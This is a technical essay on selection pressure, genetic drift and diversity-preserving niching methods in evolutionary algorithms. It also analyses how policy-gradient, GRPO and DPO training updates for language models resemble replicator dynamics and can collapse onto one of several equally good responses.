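Tournaments are the easiest to follow. A candidate of the best type fails to win only if every member of the tournament belongs to some other type. If the best type has share $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^s$, and the expected new share is $1-(1-p)^s$. With two-way tournaments, a best type that starts at 1% of the population grows as follows:

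| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of best type | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 27% | 47% | 72% | 92% | 99.4% |

The share almost doubles in each generation while the type is rare, and its last competitors then disappear quickly. The size of the best type's advantage makes no difference. Goldberg and Deb show that the takeover time for a population of $n$ is approximately $(\ln n+\ln\ln n)/\ln s$. The table below applies their results to 256 candidates, all different at the start. They did not analyse truncation, but if the algorithm keeps the best half, the best type doubles each generation until it fills the population.

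| Selection scheme | Next share of the best type | Approximate takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate, fitness evenly spaced from near 0 to 1 | $p f/\bar f$ | 1,400 generations |
| Linear ranking at full strength | $1-(1-p)^2$ | 10 generations |
| Two-way tournament | $1-(1-p)^2$ | 10 generations |
| Sixteen-way tournament | $1-(1-p)^{16}$ | 3 generations |
| Truncation to the best half | $\min(1,2p)$ | 8 generations |

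Developers can reduce selection pressure in a tournament by letting the better candidate win only some of the time. If it wins 60% of two-way tournaments, a rare best type initially grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation instead of 2. At 50%, fitness has no influence on selection.

These takeover times assume that the best candidate is already in the population. In a real search, the algorithm still has to build that candidate, so the times don't measure how long it needs to solve a problem. Goldberg and Deb treat them as a rough guide to how long a run can continue before mutation becomes its main source of new candidates.

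### What each round of selection discards

Takeover time measures how quickly the best candidate spreads through the population. To measure how many candidates leave no copies, Blickle and Thiele (1995) introduced loss of diversity, the proportion of the population that selection does not choose in one generation. They estimated it at 25% for two-way tournaments.

Motoki, in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* (2002), found that this estimate was much too low. In a large population, the true figure for two-way tournaments is 43%. The difference comes from chance. Rank the candidates from worst to best and let $x$ be a candidate's relative position, from 0 to 1. A two-way tournament gives it $2x$ copies on average. The earlier estimate treats these averages as if they were exact, so that only candidates in the bottom half lose ground. The average of $1-2x$ over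 that half is 50%, which makes a loss of 25% of the whole population. But a candidate that should receive $2x$ copies on average receives none with probability of about $e^{-2x}$. Averaging this over the whole population gives

$$\int_0^1 e^{-2x}\,dx=\tfrac12\left(1-e^{-2}\right)\approx 0.43.$$

Even the best candidate gets no copies about 13.5% of the time, although it gets two on average. Many algorithms therefore use elitism, a rule that always keeps the best candidate. Without elitism, the smooth growth from 1% to 99% may never begin if the population contains only one copy of the best type.

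| Selection scheme | Blickle and Thiele's estimate | Motoki's value for large populations |
|---|---|---|
| Random copying | – | 37% |
| Two-way tournament | 25% | 43% |
| Three-way tournament | 39% | 50% |
| Ten-way tournament | 70% | 73% |
| Truncation to the best half | 50% | 57% |

The first row is perhaps the most surprising, because copying candidates at random already leaves out 37% of them, and a two-way tournament adds only about 6 percentage points. Selection mainly changes which candidates disappear. The measure also counts individual candidates rather than types, so losing 43 of 100 candidates removes 43 routes if they are all different but none if they are all identical.

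### How equally fit types disappear

Random changes in a population's makeup accumulate and can eliminate a type that is as fit as its rivals. This process is called genetic drift. Suppose a population contains two equally fit types in equal numbers, and chance gives one of them 53% of the next generation. The next round of copying starts from 53%, with no tendency to return to 50%. The shares keep changing at random until one type disappears, and without mutation it cannot return. Because the types are equally fit, each type's expected share stays constant, so its chance of eventually filling the population equals its starting share. A type that starts at 5% therefore has a 95% chance of disappearing.

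Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, measured how long drift takes by giving every candidate the same fitness, switching off mutation and crossover, and counting the generations until all candidates were identical. In populations that began with very varied strings, roulette-wheel selection, which makes a separate random draw for each copy, took an average of 205 generations with 100 candidates, 394 with 200 and 818 with 400, over 100 runs each. Drift therefore took about twice as many generations as there were candidates. This is much slower than takeover by a clearly better type, but a long run gives a small population plenty of time to become uniform.

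The sampling method strongly affects how fast a population drifts. Stochastic universal sampling places evenly spaced markers around the roulette wheel and spins it once. If all candidates are equally fit, each receives exactly one copy. The populations that Gulayeva and colleagues tested under these conditions were still varied after 100,000 generations. Drift is also slower with two-way tournaments if every candidate enters the same number of them. With 100 candidates and 10-bit strings, populations selected this way stayed varied for 396 generations on average, compared with 175 for the roulette wheel.

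Ranking brings some of the noise back because it arbitrarily places some equally fit candidates above others, then rewards those placed higher. Even with stochastic universal sampling, full-strength linear ranking made populations of 300 uniform after about 1,200 generations. A scheme that always produces winners and losers can therefore eliminate types that are as good as the ones it keeps. A preference method can do much the same when it pairs the best-scoring and worst-scoring of several good responses.

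### Premature convergence

Premature convergence occurs when a population becomes uniform, and so can no longer search widely, before the algorithm has properly explored the possible solutions. Hutter and Legg's *Fitness Uniform Optimization* describes a typical case. An algorithm finds a local optimum, a candidate that is better than everything close to it but not the best overall. Improvements on it are hard to find, so it remains the fittest candidate available for a while, and its copies fill the population within a few rounds. The candidates it displaces may have included material for a better solution, so the population is then less likely to find an improvement than before.

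Selection can also eliminate good features because of the other features they appear with. Goldberg and Deb explain that early in a search, a candidate's score depends mainly on its most important features. A minor feature, even a harmful one, spreads if it happens to be in the same candidate as a valuable major one. By the time the major features are settled and the minor ones begin to matter, the better version of a minor feature may be gone.

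Lowering the selection pressure is only a partial remedy. Hutter and Legg note that an algorithm with too little pressure makes no progress, while one with too much mutation becomes an inefficient random search. Weak selection also gives drift more time to act. Goldberg and Deb considered slowing selection until mistakes became rare, but thought this would probably take too long to be practical. They thought it more sensible to start with low pressure and increase it during the run.

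*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) describes a test problem by Lässig and Sudholt in which the damage is easiest to see. The candidates are strings of zeros and ones, divided into blocks. In the first block, a string earns a point for each identical bit at the start, so 111010 and 000110 both score 3. But the score for zeros stops rising at a low limit, while the score for ones can keep rising until the block is full. The next block, which offers the same choice, starts to count only when the first is full of ones.

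Early scores don't indicate that ones are better, so in each block drift carries the whole population to one side or the other, with a probability of about one half for each. By the time the difference affects scores, a population on the wrong side would have to flip many bits at once to recover. The chance that all 20 blocks drift to the right side is about one in a million. The population therefore loses variety before selection can favour the better type, and this loss harms the final result.

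### Methods that keep several groups alive

Niching techniques keep several distinct groups of good candidates in one population. Most do this by changing which candidates compete with each other, or how much fitness counts in a crowded region.

**Fitness sharing** divides a candidate's fitness by the approximate number of candidates like it. John Holland proposed the idea, and Goldberg and Richardson gave it its usual form in 1987. As Oliveto, Sudholt and Zarges (2019), in *On the Benefits and Risks of Using Fitness Sharing for Multimodal Optimisation*, set it out, the shared fitness of candidate $x$ in population $P$ is

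$$f'(x)=\frac{f(x)}{\sum_{y\in P}\mathrm{sh}(x,y)},\qquad \mathrm{sh}(x,y)=\max\left\{0,\;1-\left(\frac{d(x,y)}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}\right\}.$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two candidates, $\sigma$ is the distance beyond which they no longer share fitness, and $\alpha$ sets the shape of the decline and usually equals 1. An identical candidate adds 1 to the sum, one at distance $\sigma/2$ adds 0.5 when $\alpha = 1$, and one farther away than $\sigma$ adds nothing. The sum includes $x$ itself, so an isolated candidate keeps its full fitness.

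Now suppose the population consists of separate groups, each made up of $n_i$ identical candidates with fitness $f_i$. Every member of a group has shared fitness $f_i/n_i$. Groups that are small for their fitness grow and overcrowded ones shrink until $f_i/n_i$ is the same for every group, which makes group sizes proportional to fitness. With proportionate selection, the expected sizes reach this balance in a single generation, because a group's expected share of the next generation is proportional to its total shared fitness, $n_i\times f_i/n_i=f_i$, whatever its current size. The underlying idea in *The Nature of Niching* (Horn, 1997) is that dividing a finite resource among competing organisms limits how many can depend on it.

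*Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited* (Sareni and Krähenbühl, 1998) uses a test function with five peaks of heights 1.00, 0.95, 0.77, 0.50 and 0.25. With fitness sharing, a population of 100 would have about 29, 27, 22, 14 and 7 candidates on them at the balance point. Squaring the fitness before sharing would cut the number on the lowest peak, which is only a quarter as high as the best, from 7 to about 2. However, Sareni and Krähenbühl warn that raising fitness to a high power can bring back premature convergence.

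They regard the choice of $\sigma$ as the method's main weakness. A good value depends on how far apart the peaks are, which is usually unknown, and a single value may not suit all peaks. Sharing also protects only groups that have members, so it cannot help a peak once drift has removed its last candidate. In their tests without mutation, stochastic universal sampling kept the peaks occupied most reliably, while tournament selection did not produce stable groups.

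**Crowding** leaves fitness unchanged and makes new candidates replace similar ones. In De Jong's original 1975 version, a new candidate replaces the most similar member of a small random sample. The sample often contains nothing similar, so the new candidate displaces a member of another group. Mahfoud's deterministic crowding avoids most of these errors by having each child compete with its most similar parent and replace it only if the child is better. Like De Jong's version, restricted tournament selection finds the most similar member of a random sample, but it keeps whichever is fitter, that member or the new candidate.

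**Clearing**, which Pétrowski introduced in *A clearing procedure as a niching method for genetic algorithms* (1996), gives all of a group's resources to its best members. The algorithm marks the fittest candidate as a winner and sets the fitness of every other candidate within a chosen radius to zero. It then repeats this with the fittest remaining candidate. A variant allows several winners per group. Unlike sharing, clearing does not reduce a winner's fitness when many similar candidates surround it.

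**Island models** split the population into subpopulations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange candidates. On the problem with blocks of ones and zeros, each island chooses randomly between ones and zeros in each block. If exchanges are rare enough for the better choice to produce fitter candidates first, those candidates replace those on the other islands, and every island starts the next block from a good position. With ten islands, the chance that at least one chooses correctly in each of 20 blocks is about 98%. Lässig and Sudholt proved that a suitable island model solves the problem in a time that grows moderately with the problem's size, while both a single large population and islands that never exchange candidates need exponential time with high probability.

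Some more recent methods select directly for difference. Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed, ignores the goal during the search. It scores a candidate by its average distance, in a space of behaviours, from its nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. For a robot in a maze, the behaviour might be its final position. A robot that reaches a new dead end then scores well even if it is farther from the exit, which helps when the direct route towards the exit is blocked.

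MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, selects for quality as well as diversity. Users choose a few features, such as a robot's height and weight, and divide the possible values into a grid. Each cell stores the best candidate found so far with those features. The algorithm picks a stored candidate at random, mutates it, and places the result in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a worse candidate. Tall robots therefore never compete with short ones. The method's weakness is its dependence on the chosen features, because candidates that differ only in other ways still compete for the same cell.

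### What researchers have proved on a problem with two peaks

Theorists often compare these methods on TwoMax, a simple problem with two equally good solutions. A candidate is a string of $n$ bits, and its fitness is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. The two best solutions are therefore the string of all ones and the string of all zeros, and the least fit strings have equal numbers of ones and zeros. The goal is to keep both best solutions in the population at the same time.

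Oliveto and colleagues note that a simple hill-climber with random restarts will soon find both peaks of TwoMax, one after the other. TwoMax therefore tests whether a population can keep two good answers, and is a weak test of whether an algorithm can find one.

The basic algorithm keeps $\mu$ candidates. At each step it picks one uniformly at random, copies it, and flips each bit of the copy with probability $1/n$. The copy replaces the worst candidate if it is at least as fit. The table gives the main results for this algorithm and its variants. Friedrich and colleagues proved several of them in 2009, and Sudholt restates them for the goal of holding both peaks. Successful methods take at most on the order of $\mu n\log n$ steps in expectation. In the rows with a chance near zero, the failure persists for at least exponentially many steps in $n$.

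| Method | Chance of finding both peaks | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity mechanism | near 0 for large $n$ | $\mu$ grows more slowly than $n/\log n$ |
| No duplicate strings | near 0 for large $n$ | $\mu$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$ |
| No duplicate fitness values | near 0 for large $n$ | $\mu$ at most polynomial in $n$ |
| Deterministic crowding | at least $1-2^{-\mu+1}$ | $\mu$ at most polynomial in $n$ |
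| Fitness sharing | 1 | $\mu\ge 3$, $\sigma=n/2$, one new candidate per step |
| Clearing | 1 | $\mu\ge\kappa n^2/4$ and polynomial in $n$, radius $n/2$, $\kappa$ winners per group |
| Probabilistic crowding | near 0 for large $n$ | any $\mu$ |

**The plain algorithm** fails because it copies the first peak it finds faster than it finds the second. Suppose each string has $n=1{,}000$ bits and the population has $\mu=10$ candidates. One candidate has just reached all zeros, and the other nine are each one bit short of all ones. To reach all ones, the algorithm must pick one of the nine and flip only the one wrong bit, which takes about 3,000 steps on average. Copies of the all-zeros string fill the population in only about 80 steps. After that, reaching the other peak would require all 1,000 bits to flip at once.

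Always removing the worst candidate is a strong form of selection, although Sudholt describes the selection pressure here as quite low because every candidate has the same chance of becoming a parent. Goldberg and Deb found that such removal makes a rare best type grow by a factor of at least $e\approx2.7$ per population's worth of offspring, compared with 2 for two-way tournaments. The theorem shows that an equal chance of becoming a parent is not enough to prevent failure, but it doesn't show that a plain algorithm would fail under every weak form of selection.

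**Banning duplicate strings** prevents exact copies, but not near copies. The $n$ strings with a single one and $n-1$ zeros are each almost as fit as the string of all zeros. They fill the population in place of the copies, and they are usually fitter than the candidates still climbing the other side. The population then consists of different strings that all belong to one peak. A ban on repeated wording would similarly leave a language model free to give the same suggestion in many paraphrases.

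**Banning duplicate fitness values** is stricter, since only one candidate may hold each score and a new candidate replaces the old one with the same score. This forces the population to spread down the slope from the first peak it reaches. Strings on opposite slopes can have equal scores, so the spreading candidates replace those on the other slope. If the first peak is all zeros, a string near it can easily move down by flipping any of its many zeros, while a string nearing the all-ones peak has to flip one of its few remaining zeros to move up. Candidates on the second slope therefore tend to be replaced before they reach its peak.

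This result also bears on Hutter and Legg's method, which picks a fitness level at random and then copies a candidate near that level. They wanted to find a single best candidate without having to define similarity, and they accept that their method treats different peaks of equal height as alike, since a score alone cannot distinguish two equally good answers.

In **deterministic crowding** without crossover, each child competes only with its own parent, so the population consists of $\mu$ independent lines of descent. Each line climbs to one of the two peaks with equal probability, so all of them end at the same peak with probability $2\times2^{-\mu}=2^{-\mu+1}$, which is one in 512 for ten lines. The method works because one line cannot displace another, but nothing directs the lines to different peaks. If each line had only a 1% chance of ending at the second peak, at least one of ten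 lines would reach it in about 10% of runs.

**Fitness sharing** does push candidates apart, but it needs a population of at least three. In a small example with $n=100$ and $\sigma=50$, distance is the difference in the number of ones. Two candidates are all zeros, and a third has 20 ones, which gives it a fitness of 80. The next step adds another all-zeros string. Each all-zeros string now has a shared fitness of $100/(3+0.6)=27.8$, while the string with 20 ones has $80/(1+3\times0.6)=28.6$. The algorithm therefore removes an all-zeros string and keeps the one with 20 ones, even though its raw fitness is the lowest.

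With $\mu=2$, the same event leaves only two all-zeros strings against the outlier. Their shared fitness is $100/2.6=38.5$ and the outlier's is $80/2.2=36.4$, so selection removes the outlier. Oliveto and colleagues proved that a population of two ends with both candidates on the same peak more than half the time, which is worse than deterministic crowding. A population of three or more may climb one slope together at first, but crowding at the top eventually gives the outermost candidate the highest shared fitness. Its descendants then move back down the slope, cross the middle, and climb the other side.

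The guarantee applies when the algorithm adds one candidate at a time. If it adds many, a group can become so crowded that all its members score badly, and selection then removes the whole group. Oliveto and colleagues give a case where two copies of a peak produce several clones and two slightly worse neighbours, after which only the neighbours survive. In their experiments, sharing worked when the number of new candidates was less than half the population size, and almost always failed when it was at least as large as the population. The proofs also measure distance by the number of ones in each string, which uses knowledge of the problem. Experiments with a general distance between strings gave similar results, but without a proof.

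**Clearing** reaches the second peak less directly. Once the first peak has its winners, every other candidate within the radius has a fitness of zero, so selection no longer keeps it there. These candidates change at random and tend to move away, because most mutations near a peak lead away from it. However, the winners keep producing offspring close to the peak, and these can replace the candidates that are moving away. This effect is weaker in a large population. The sufficient size in the table is 2,500 candidates for 100 bits and one winner per group. Covantes Osuna and Sudholt (2018), in *On the Runtime Analysis of the Clearing Diversity-Preserving Mechanism*, also prove that much smaller populations fail, because the winners' offspring repeatedly take over before any candidate escapes. The advantage of clearing is that it works with a general distance and on peaks with different slopes.

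Clearing can also use very small groups, each made up of solutions with the same number of ones. It then behaves much like a MAP-Elites grid, and a population large enough to hold all $n+1$ groups finds both peaks.

**Probabilistic crowding** fails in the opposite way, keeping the population varied but hardly improving it. The child replaces its parent with a probability proportional to the child's fitness, which gives less fit groups a better chance of surviving. But a parent and child differ by only a few bits, so their fitness is usually similar. If their scores are 80 and 81, the better one wins only 50.3% of the time. *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (Covantes Osuna and Sudholt, 2018) proves that the population remains hardly better than random strings, even after exponential time.

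The same work shows that the success of restricted tournament selection depends on the size of its random sample. A large enough sample nearly always includes a member of the new candidate's own group, and the method then succeeds much as deterministic crowding does. A small sample may include only members of the other group, so the candidate may displace one of them, and the population can then converge on one peak.

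### When fast convergence does no harm

Sareni and Krähenbühl consider ordinary selection well suited to problems with a single peak. Every improvement on such a problem leads towards the same solution, so the discarded candidates would not have led to a different one. A population that fills up with copies of its best member can still improve by mutation.

Fast convergence can also be harmless on problems with several peaks, depending on what the user needs. On TwoMax, a user who wants only one perfect string loses nothing when the plain algorithm drops the other peak. On the problem with blocks of ones and zeros, fast convergence hurts even a user who wants only one answer, because the population settles on one side before the scores can show which is better. Restarts help if each run has a reasonable chance of success, but they are of little use when that chance is one in a million.

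Goldberg and Deb also discuss deliberately fast selection, which secures the obviously good features first and relies on mutation to restore whatever was lost. This works if the missing pieces are small. If mutation flips each of 100 bits with probability 1/100, a given missing bit flips about once in every 100 copies. If three bits are useful only together, all three flip in the same copy about once in a million copies. For six bits, this happens about once in a trillion copies, which is too rare to recover the lost solution in practice.

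## How far a model's training update resembles evolutionary selection

An evolutionary algorithm copies some candidates and discards others, whereas training a language model raises or lowers the probability of each possible response. The two processes can follow the same equation if a response's probability is treated as its share of a population and its reward as its fitness. Whether they do depends on the update rule, which also determines what happens to a response that is just as good as another but less common.

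The simplest case is a model with one prompt and a handful of possible responses. Each response has its own adjustable number, a logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

Raising a response's logit by 1 multiplies its probability relative to every other response by $e$, or about 2.7. Real models share parameters among responses, which changes some of the results, but the small model shows the basic forces.

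### The replicator equation

Under proportionate selection, a type with share $p_i$ and fitness $f_i$ has an expected share of $p_i f_i/\bar f$ in the next generation. Let the fitness be $1+\varepsilon r_i$, where $r_i$ is the reward and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The share then changes by about $\varepsilon p_i(r_i-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink towards zero, and counting time in steps of $\varepsilon$, gives the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory:

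$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

Dividing by $p_i$ gives the relative growth rate of each response. Subtracting one response's rate from another's gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=r_i-r_j.$$

The average reward cancels out. If a model makes one good suggestion twice as often as another equally good one, it will still do so after it has stopped making bad suggestions.

Policy gradient methods, including GRPO, change a model's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest for a given size of change. The plain gradient measures that size by how far the parameters move, and the natural policy gradient measures it by how much the probabilities move. In the small model, the plain gradient of the average reward with respect to logit $i$ is $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$. The natural policy gradient multiplies the vector of these values by the inverse of the Fisher information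 matrix, $F=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$, which describes how the probabilities respond to the logits. That vector equals $F$ times the vector of rewards, so $F$ and its inverse cancel, and each logit rises at the rate $r_i$, apart from a constant that shifts all logits equally and does not affect the probabilities. Any two logits therefore separate at the rate $r_i-r_j$, as in the replicator equation. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* and note that the ratios among equally rewarded options stay fixed.

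Only exact ties have this protection. Suppose two good responses start at 3 to 2 and a judge scores them 1.00 and 0.95. The replicator equation multiplies their ratio by $e^{0.05t}$, so it reaches 99 to 1 after about 84 units of time. A bad response with a reward of zero that started at 50% would fall to 1% in about 5 units. That leaves plenty of time to stop training after the bad response has nearly disappeared and before the lower-scoring good one does, but a long enough run would turn a trivial difference in score into near-total dominance.

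### The extra factor in the plain gradient

Without the Fisher matrix, logit $i$ rises at the rate $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$, and the ratio of two responses follows

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)-p_j\,(r_j-\bar r).$$

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove this as Theorem 3.1 of *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. Each response's update is now multiplied by its probability, because a response contributes to training as often as the policy samples it. For two responses with the same reward $r$, the right-hand side is $(p_i-p_j)(r-\bar r)$. When $r$ is above the average reward $\bar r$, the more common response becomes even more common relative to the other. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, reach a matching result for GRPO without a KL penalty. They find that the expected change in the log-ratio of two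 correct solutions is proportional to the difference between their probabilities.

This plain gradient rule differs from the replicator equation, although both multiply a probability by a reward difference. The product is the change in a response's share under the replicator equation, but the change in its logit under the plain gradient. Converting logits to shares introduces a second factor of the probability. With one good and one bad response, the bad one's share $p$ falls at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$ under the replicator equation and to $[p(1-p)]^2$ under the plain gradient.

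Papers use the term "replicator" loosely. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) derives the logit rule for rewards that depend on the other responses in a group and calls it "replicator-type". *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calls GRPO's average behaviour a replicator-style flow and concludes that the good option with the highest initial probability eventually ends up with all the probability. That conclusion depends on the extra factor, because a true replicator equation would preserve the ratio between equally good options.

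Before anyone applied the factor to language models, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) identified it in the training of game-playing agents. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, they removed it by skipping the softmax step when calculating the gradient. In a 2023 blog post, TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn argued that the update equation itself might contribute to mode collapse in reinforcement learning. They proposed a modified rule under which a fixed reward moves the policy only a fixed distance from its starting point. Their results with neural networks were mixed.

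To see how much the factor matters, suppose two good responses have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and a bad one has a probability of 0.5. Each good response earns a reward of 1, and the bad one earns 0.

| Share of the bad response | Good responses, replicator equation | Good responses, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.30 and 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.54 and 0.36 | 0.62 and 0.28 |
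| 1% | 0.59 and 0.40 | 0.82 and 0.17 |
| 0.1% | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.93 and 0.07 |

Under the replicator equation, the two good responses end with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Under the plain gradient, the less likely good response first gains probability as the bad response declines, then loses it to the other good response. By the time the bad response has fallen to 1%, the less likely good response is less common than before training.

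The plain-gradient column follows from $v_i=e^{-z_i}$, a quantity that Barzdukas and colleagues use in their proof. It changes at the rate $-(r_i-\bar r)/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is the same for all responses with the same reward, so the difference between the two good responses' values stays constant. If the logits start as the logarithms of the probabilities, the values start at 3.33 and 5.00, a difference of 1.67. Training lowers both values, so the ratio between them grows. The ratio of the two probabilities is the inverse of the ratio of these values. When the bad response's probability falls to 1%, the values are about 0.44 and 2.11, so one good response is about 4.8 times as probable as the other.

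Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio keeps growing but leave open whether the probability of the weaker good response approaches zero. In the small model it does, because the changes in the logits always add up to zero. The bad response's logit falls without limit, so the good responses' logits must together rise without limit. The weaker one's logit cannot rise without limit because its $v$ never drops below 1.67. The stronger one's logit therefore must, and its probability approaches 1.

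This final stage is very slow because the remaining errors drive the divergence, and few remain. The weaker response takes roughly 500 times as long to fall to 1% as the bad response did. GRPO shortens this stage by dividing rewards by their standard deviation, which enlarges the effect of rare failures. With very large groups, however, this division changes only how fast the policy moves along the path in the table.

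### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha and colleagues' equation supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that collapse is inevitable whenever training maximizes expected reward, regardless of exploration, regularization or the optimization algorithm.

If all responses earn the same reward, $r_i-\bar r$ is zero for each of them and their probabilities don't change. *ExTra* (2026) proves the same for a sampled GRPO group with equal rewards, apart from any KL term. Lochab and colleagues show that any policy producing only correct answers maximizes expected reward, whether it spreads its probability evenly or puts it all on one answer. The feedback can operate between two equally good responses only while the policy still produces something worse, although Sinha and colleagues argue that it does not need unequal rewards. In the worked example, the ratio between outcomes grows only with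 the square root of time once the bad response is rare, whereas they infer exponential growth.

The outcome also depends on the algorithm. The natural policy gradient maximizes the same expected reward but keeps the two good responses at 3 to 2. The objective permits collapse because expected reward is the same however the good responses share the probability, but the plain gradient causes it. The abstract of the same work describes the log-ratio as evolving linearly with the difference in reward. This is the replicator law, which predicts that the ratio between equally rewarded responses does not change.

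The claim about KL regularization fails for a different reason. With a KL penalty, the reward in the update becomes

$$r_i-\beta\log\frac{p_i}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}},$$

so a response loses effective reward as it grows beyond its share under the reference model. The update stops only when the effective reward is the same for every response. This happens at the target distribution of the KL-regularized objective, where equally rewarded responses have the same ratio as in the reference model. If the example's starting policy is the reference model and $\beta=0.25$, the target is 0.59, 0.39 and 0.02. The plain gradient first pushes the good responses apart, and the penalty then brings them back. Theorem 3.1 applies only while the objective is expected reward alone, which a KL penalty changes. Sinha and colleagues themselves write later that such penalties oppose collapse and soften its effects,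 which is closer to what the equations imply.

In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove that at the KL-regularized optimum each correct response gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. They call this reinforcement bias, though it doesn't change the ratios between those responses. In the example, both good responses become 1.96 times as likely. Their other result, selection bias, does put rare responses at risk. If training scores only responses that have been sampled and checked, an unsampled correct response counts as wrong. With $\beta=0.25$, its probability relative to that of a recognized correct response falls by a factor of about 55.

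A KL penalty therefore helps preserve variety but does not guarantee it. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that under common settings the target distribution is concentrated. A penalty can also be too weak in practice. Sinha and colleagues trained a policy to cross a grid to either of two equally rewarded endpoints, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both early on, but by the end of training nearly 100% of its samples reached the first, despite an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. Spreading probability evenly over the successful paths would have left the second endpoint with 17%, so the collapse was much greater than the number of paths explains. However, this experiment did not test a penalty towards a pretrained model.

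### Pairs drawn in proportion to probability

The same reasoning applies to online DPO. Suppose the policy generates both responses in a pair, and a judge prefers response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $P_{ij}$. In the small model, a DPO update moves only the logits of the two responses in the pair, because the softmax denominators cancel. Averaging over many pairs gives

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}\;\propto\;p_i\sum_j p_j\,\big[P_{ij}-\sigma(\Delta_{ij})\big],\qquad \Delta_{ij}=\beta\log\frac{p_i}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}}-\beta\log\frac{p_j}{\pi_{\text{ref},j}}.$$

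The term $\sigma(\Delta_{ij})$ is the win rate that the current policy implies. It starts at one half, so a response's fitness is initially the amount by which its win rate against the policy's own output exceeds 50%. This fitness is multiplied by $p_i$, as in the plain gradient. If the judge always prefers good to bad and splits evenly between the two good responses, the three logits in the example start moving in the proportions +3, +2 and −5, as in reinforcement learning. WPO's exact weights have the same effect on a fixed dataset that contains each pair equally often.

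Multiplying the update by a response's current probability slows the change for rare responses, whether they are excellent or terrible. At the same win rate, a response with probability 0.001 gets one three-hundredth of the push that a response with probability 0.3 gets. The argument that on-policy data is efficient relies on this effect, because little of the training goes to errors the model rarely makes, but the same effect limits how much the model learns from its rare good answers.

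Hennes and colleagues use a simple game to show how the plain gradient can be slow to adapt. The learner scores a point for matching an opponent's coin and loses one for a mismatch. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By then the learner almost never plays tails, and the plain gradient multiplies the new advantage of tails by the tiny probability of playing it. When the researchers added a third option that always lost, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. With Hedge, an algorithm equivalent to a discrete-time replicator equation, the shortfall stayed constant.

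Off-policy data can reduce this delay by supplying responses that the policy rarely generates. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) analyses training on a model's own samples, weighted by reward, and finds that off-policy data speeds up convergence under certain conditions. The analysis assumes a single best response, so it does not cover what happens when several are equally good.

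Unlike plain reinforcement learning, DPO can correct an imbalance between two equally good responses. Each should win half of the judge's comparisons between them, so if training has pushed one ahead of its reference share, the bracket in the equation becomes negative for that response and pulls the ratio back. This works only if the data includes such pairs. The recipe that Lanchantin and colleagues used for mathematics leaves them out because it pairs correct answers only with incorrect ones.

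The multiplier also mostly does not apply to WPO's practical weights, because length normalization gives common and rare suggestions almost the same weight when their wording is similar. The equation describes sampling and exact weighting, and would greatly overstate the effect of WPO as its developers ran it.

### Chance in small groups

The equations so far describe averages, but actual training uses a limited number of samples, so chance also moves the probabilities. Suppose two good responses each have a probability of 0.25 and a bad one has 0.5. A group of four might contain the first good response twice, the second not at all, and the bad one twice. GRPO's normalized scores are then +1 for each good sample and −1 for each bad one. The first good response's logit rises, while the second's doesn't change, because it was not sampled and the scores in a group sum to zero. The first good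 response is now more probable than the second, although they started out equal.

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses the purely neutral case for text that models repeatedly regenerate from their own output. If $M$ new samples replace a fraction $\alpha$ of the text, a form with share $\mu$ has the same expected share afterwards, and the variance of its new share is $\alpha^2\mu(1-\mu)/M$. With 64 samples and full replacement, a form at 5% typically moves by 2.7 percentage points per round. Replacing only a tenth of the text reduces this to 0.27 points. These random changes are genetic drift, which gives common forms no advantage on average.

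Once luck puts one good response ahead, policy training adds to its lead, because the probability multiplier gives it larger expected updates as long as errors remain. Lochab and colleagues observed this in a small simulated policy with three correct outputs. Even when all three started with equal probabilities, GRPO without a KL penalty made the policy collapse onto one of them, chosen by chance.

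The amount of noise depends on the learning rate as well as the group size. Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, analyse the natural policy gradient with two actions and one sample per update. They separate its movement into selection, a mutation-like term and random drift, and compare it with Kimura's equation for gene frequencies in a finite population. Matching the main drift terms gives an effective population of about $1/\alpha^2$ for a learning rate $\alpha$ and rewards with a variance of 1. A rate of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 individuals and a rate of 0.1 to 100. The natural gradient preserves ratios on average but still drifts, because it compensates for rarely sampling a response by moving that response's logit much further when it appears.

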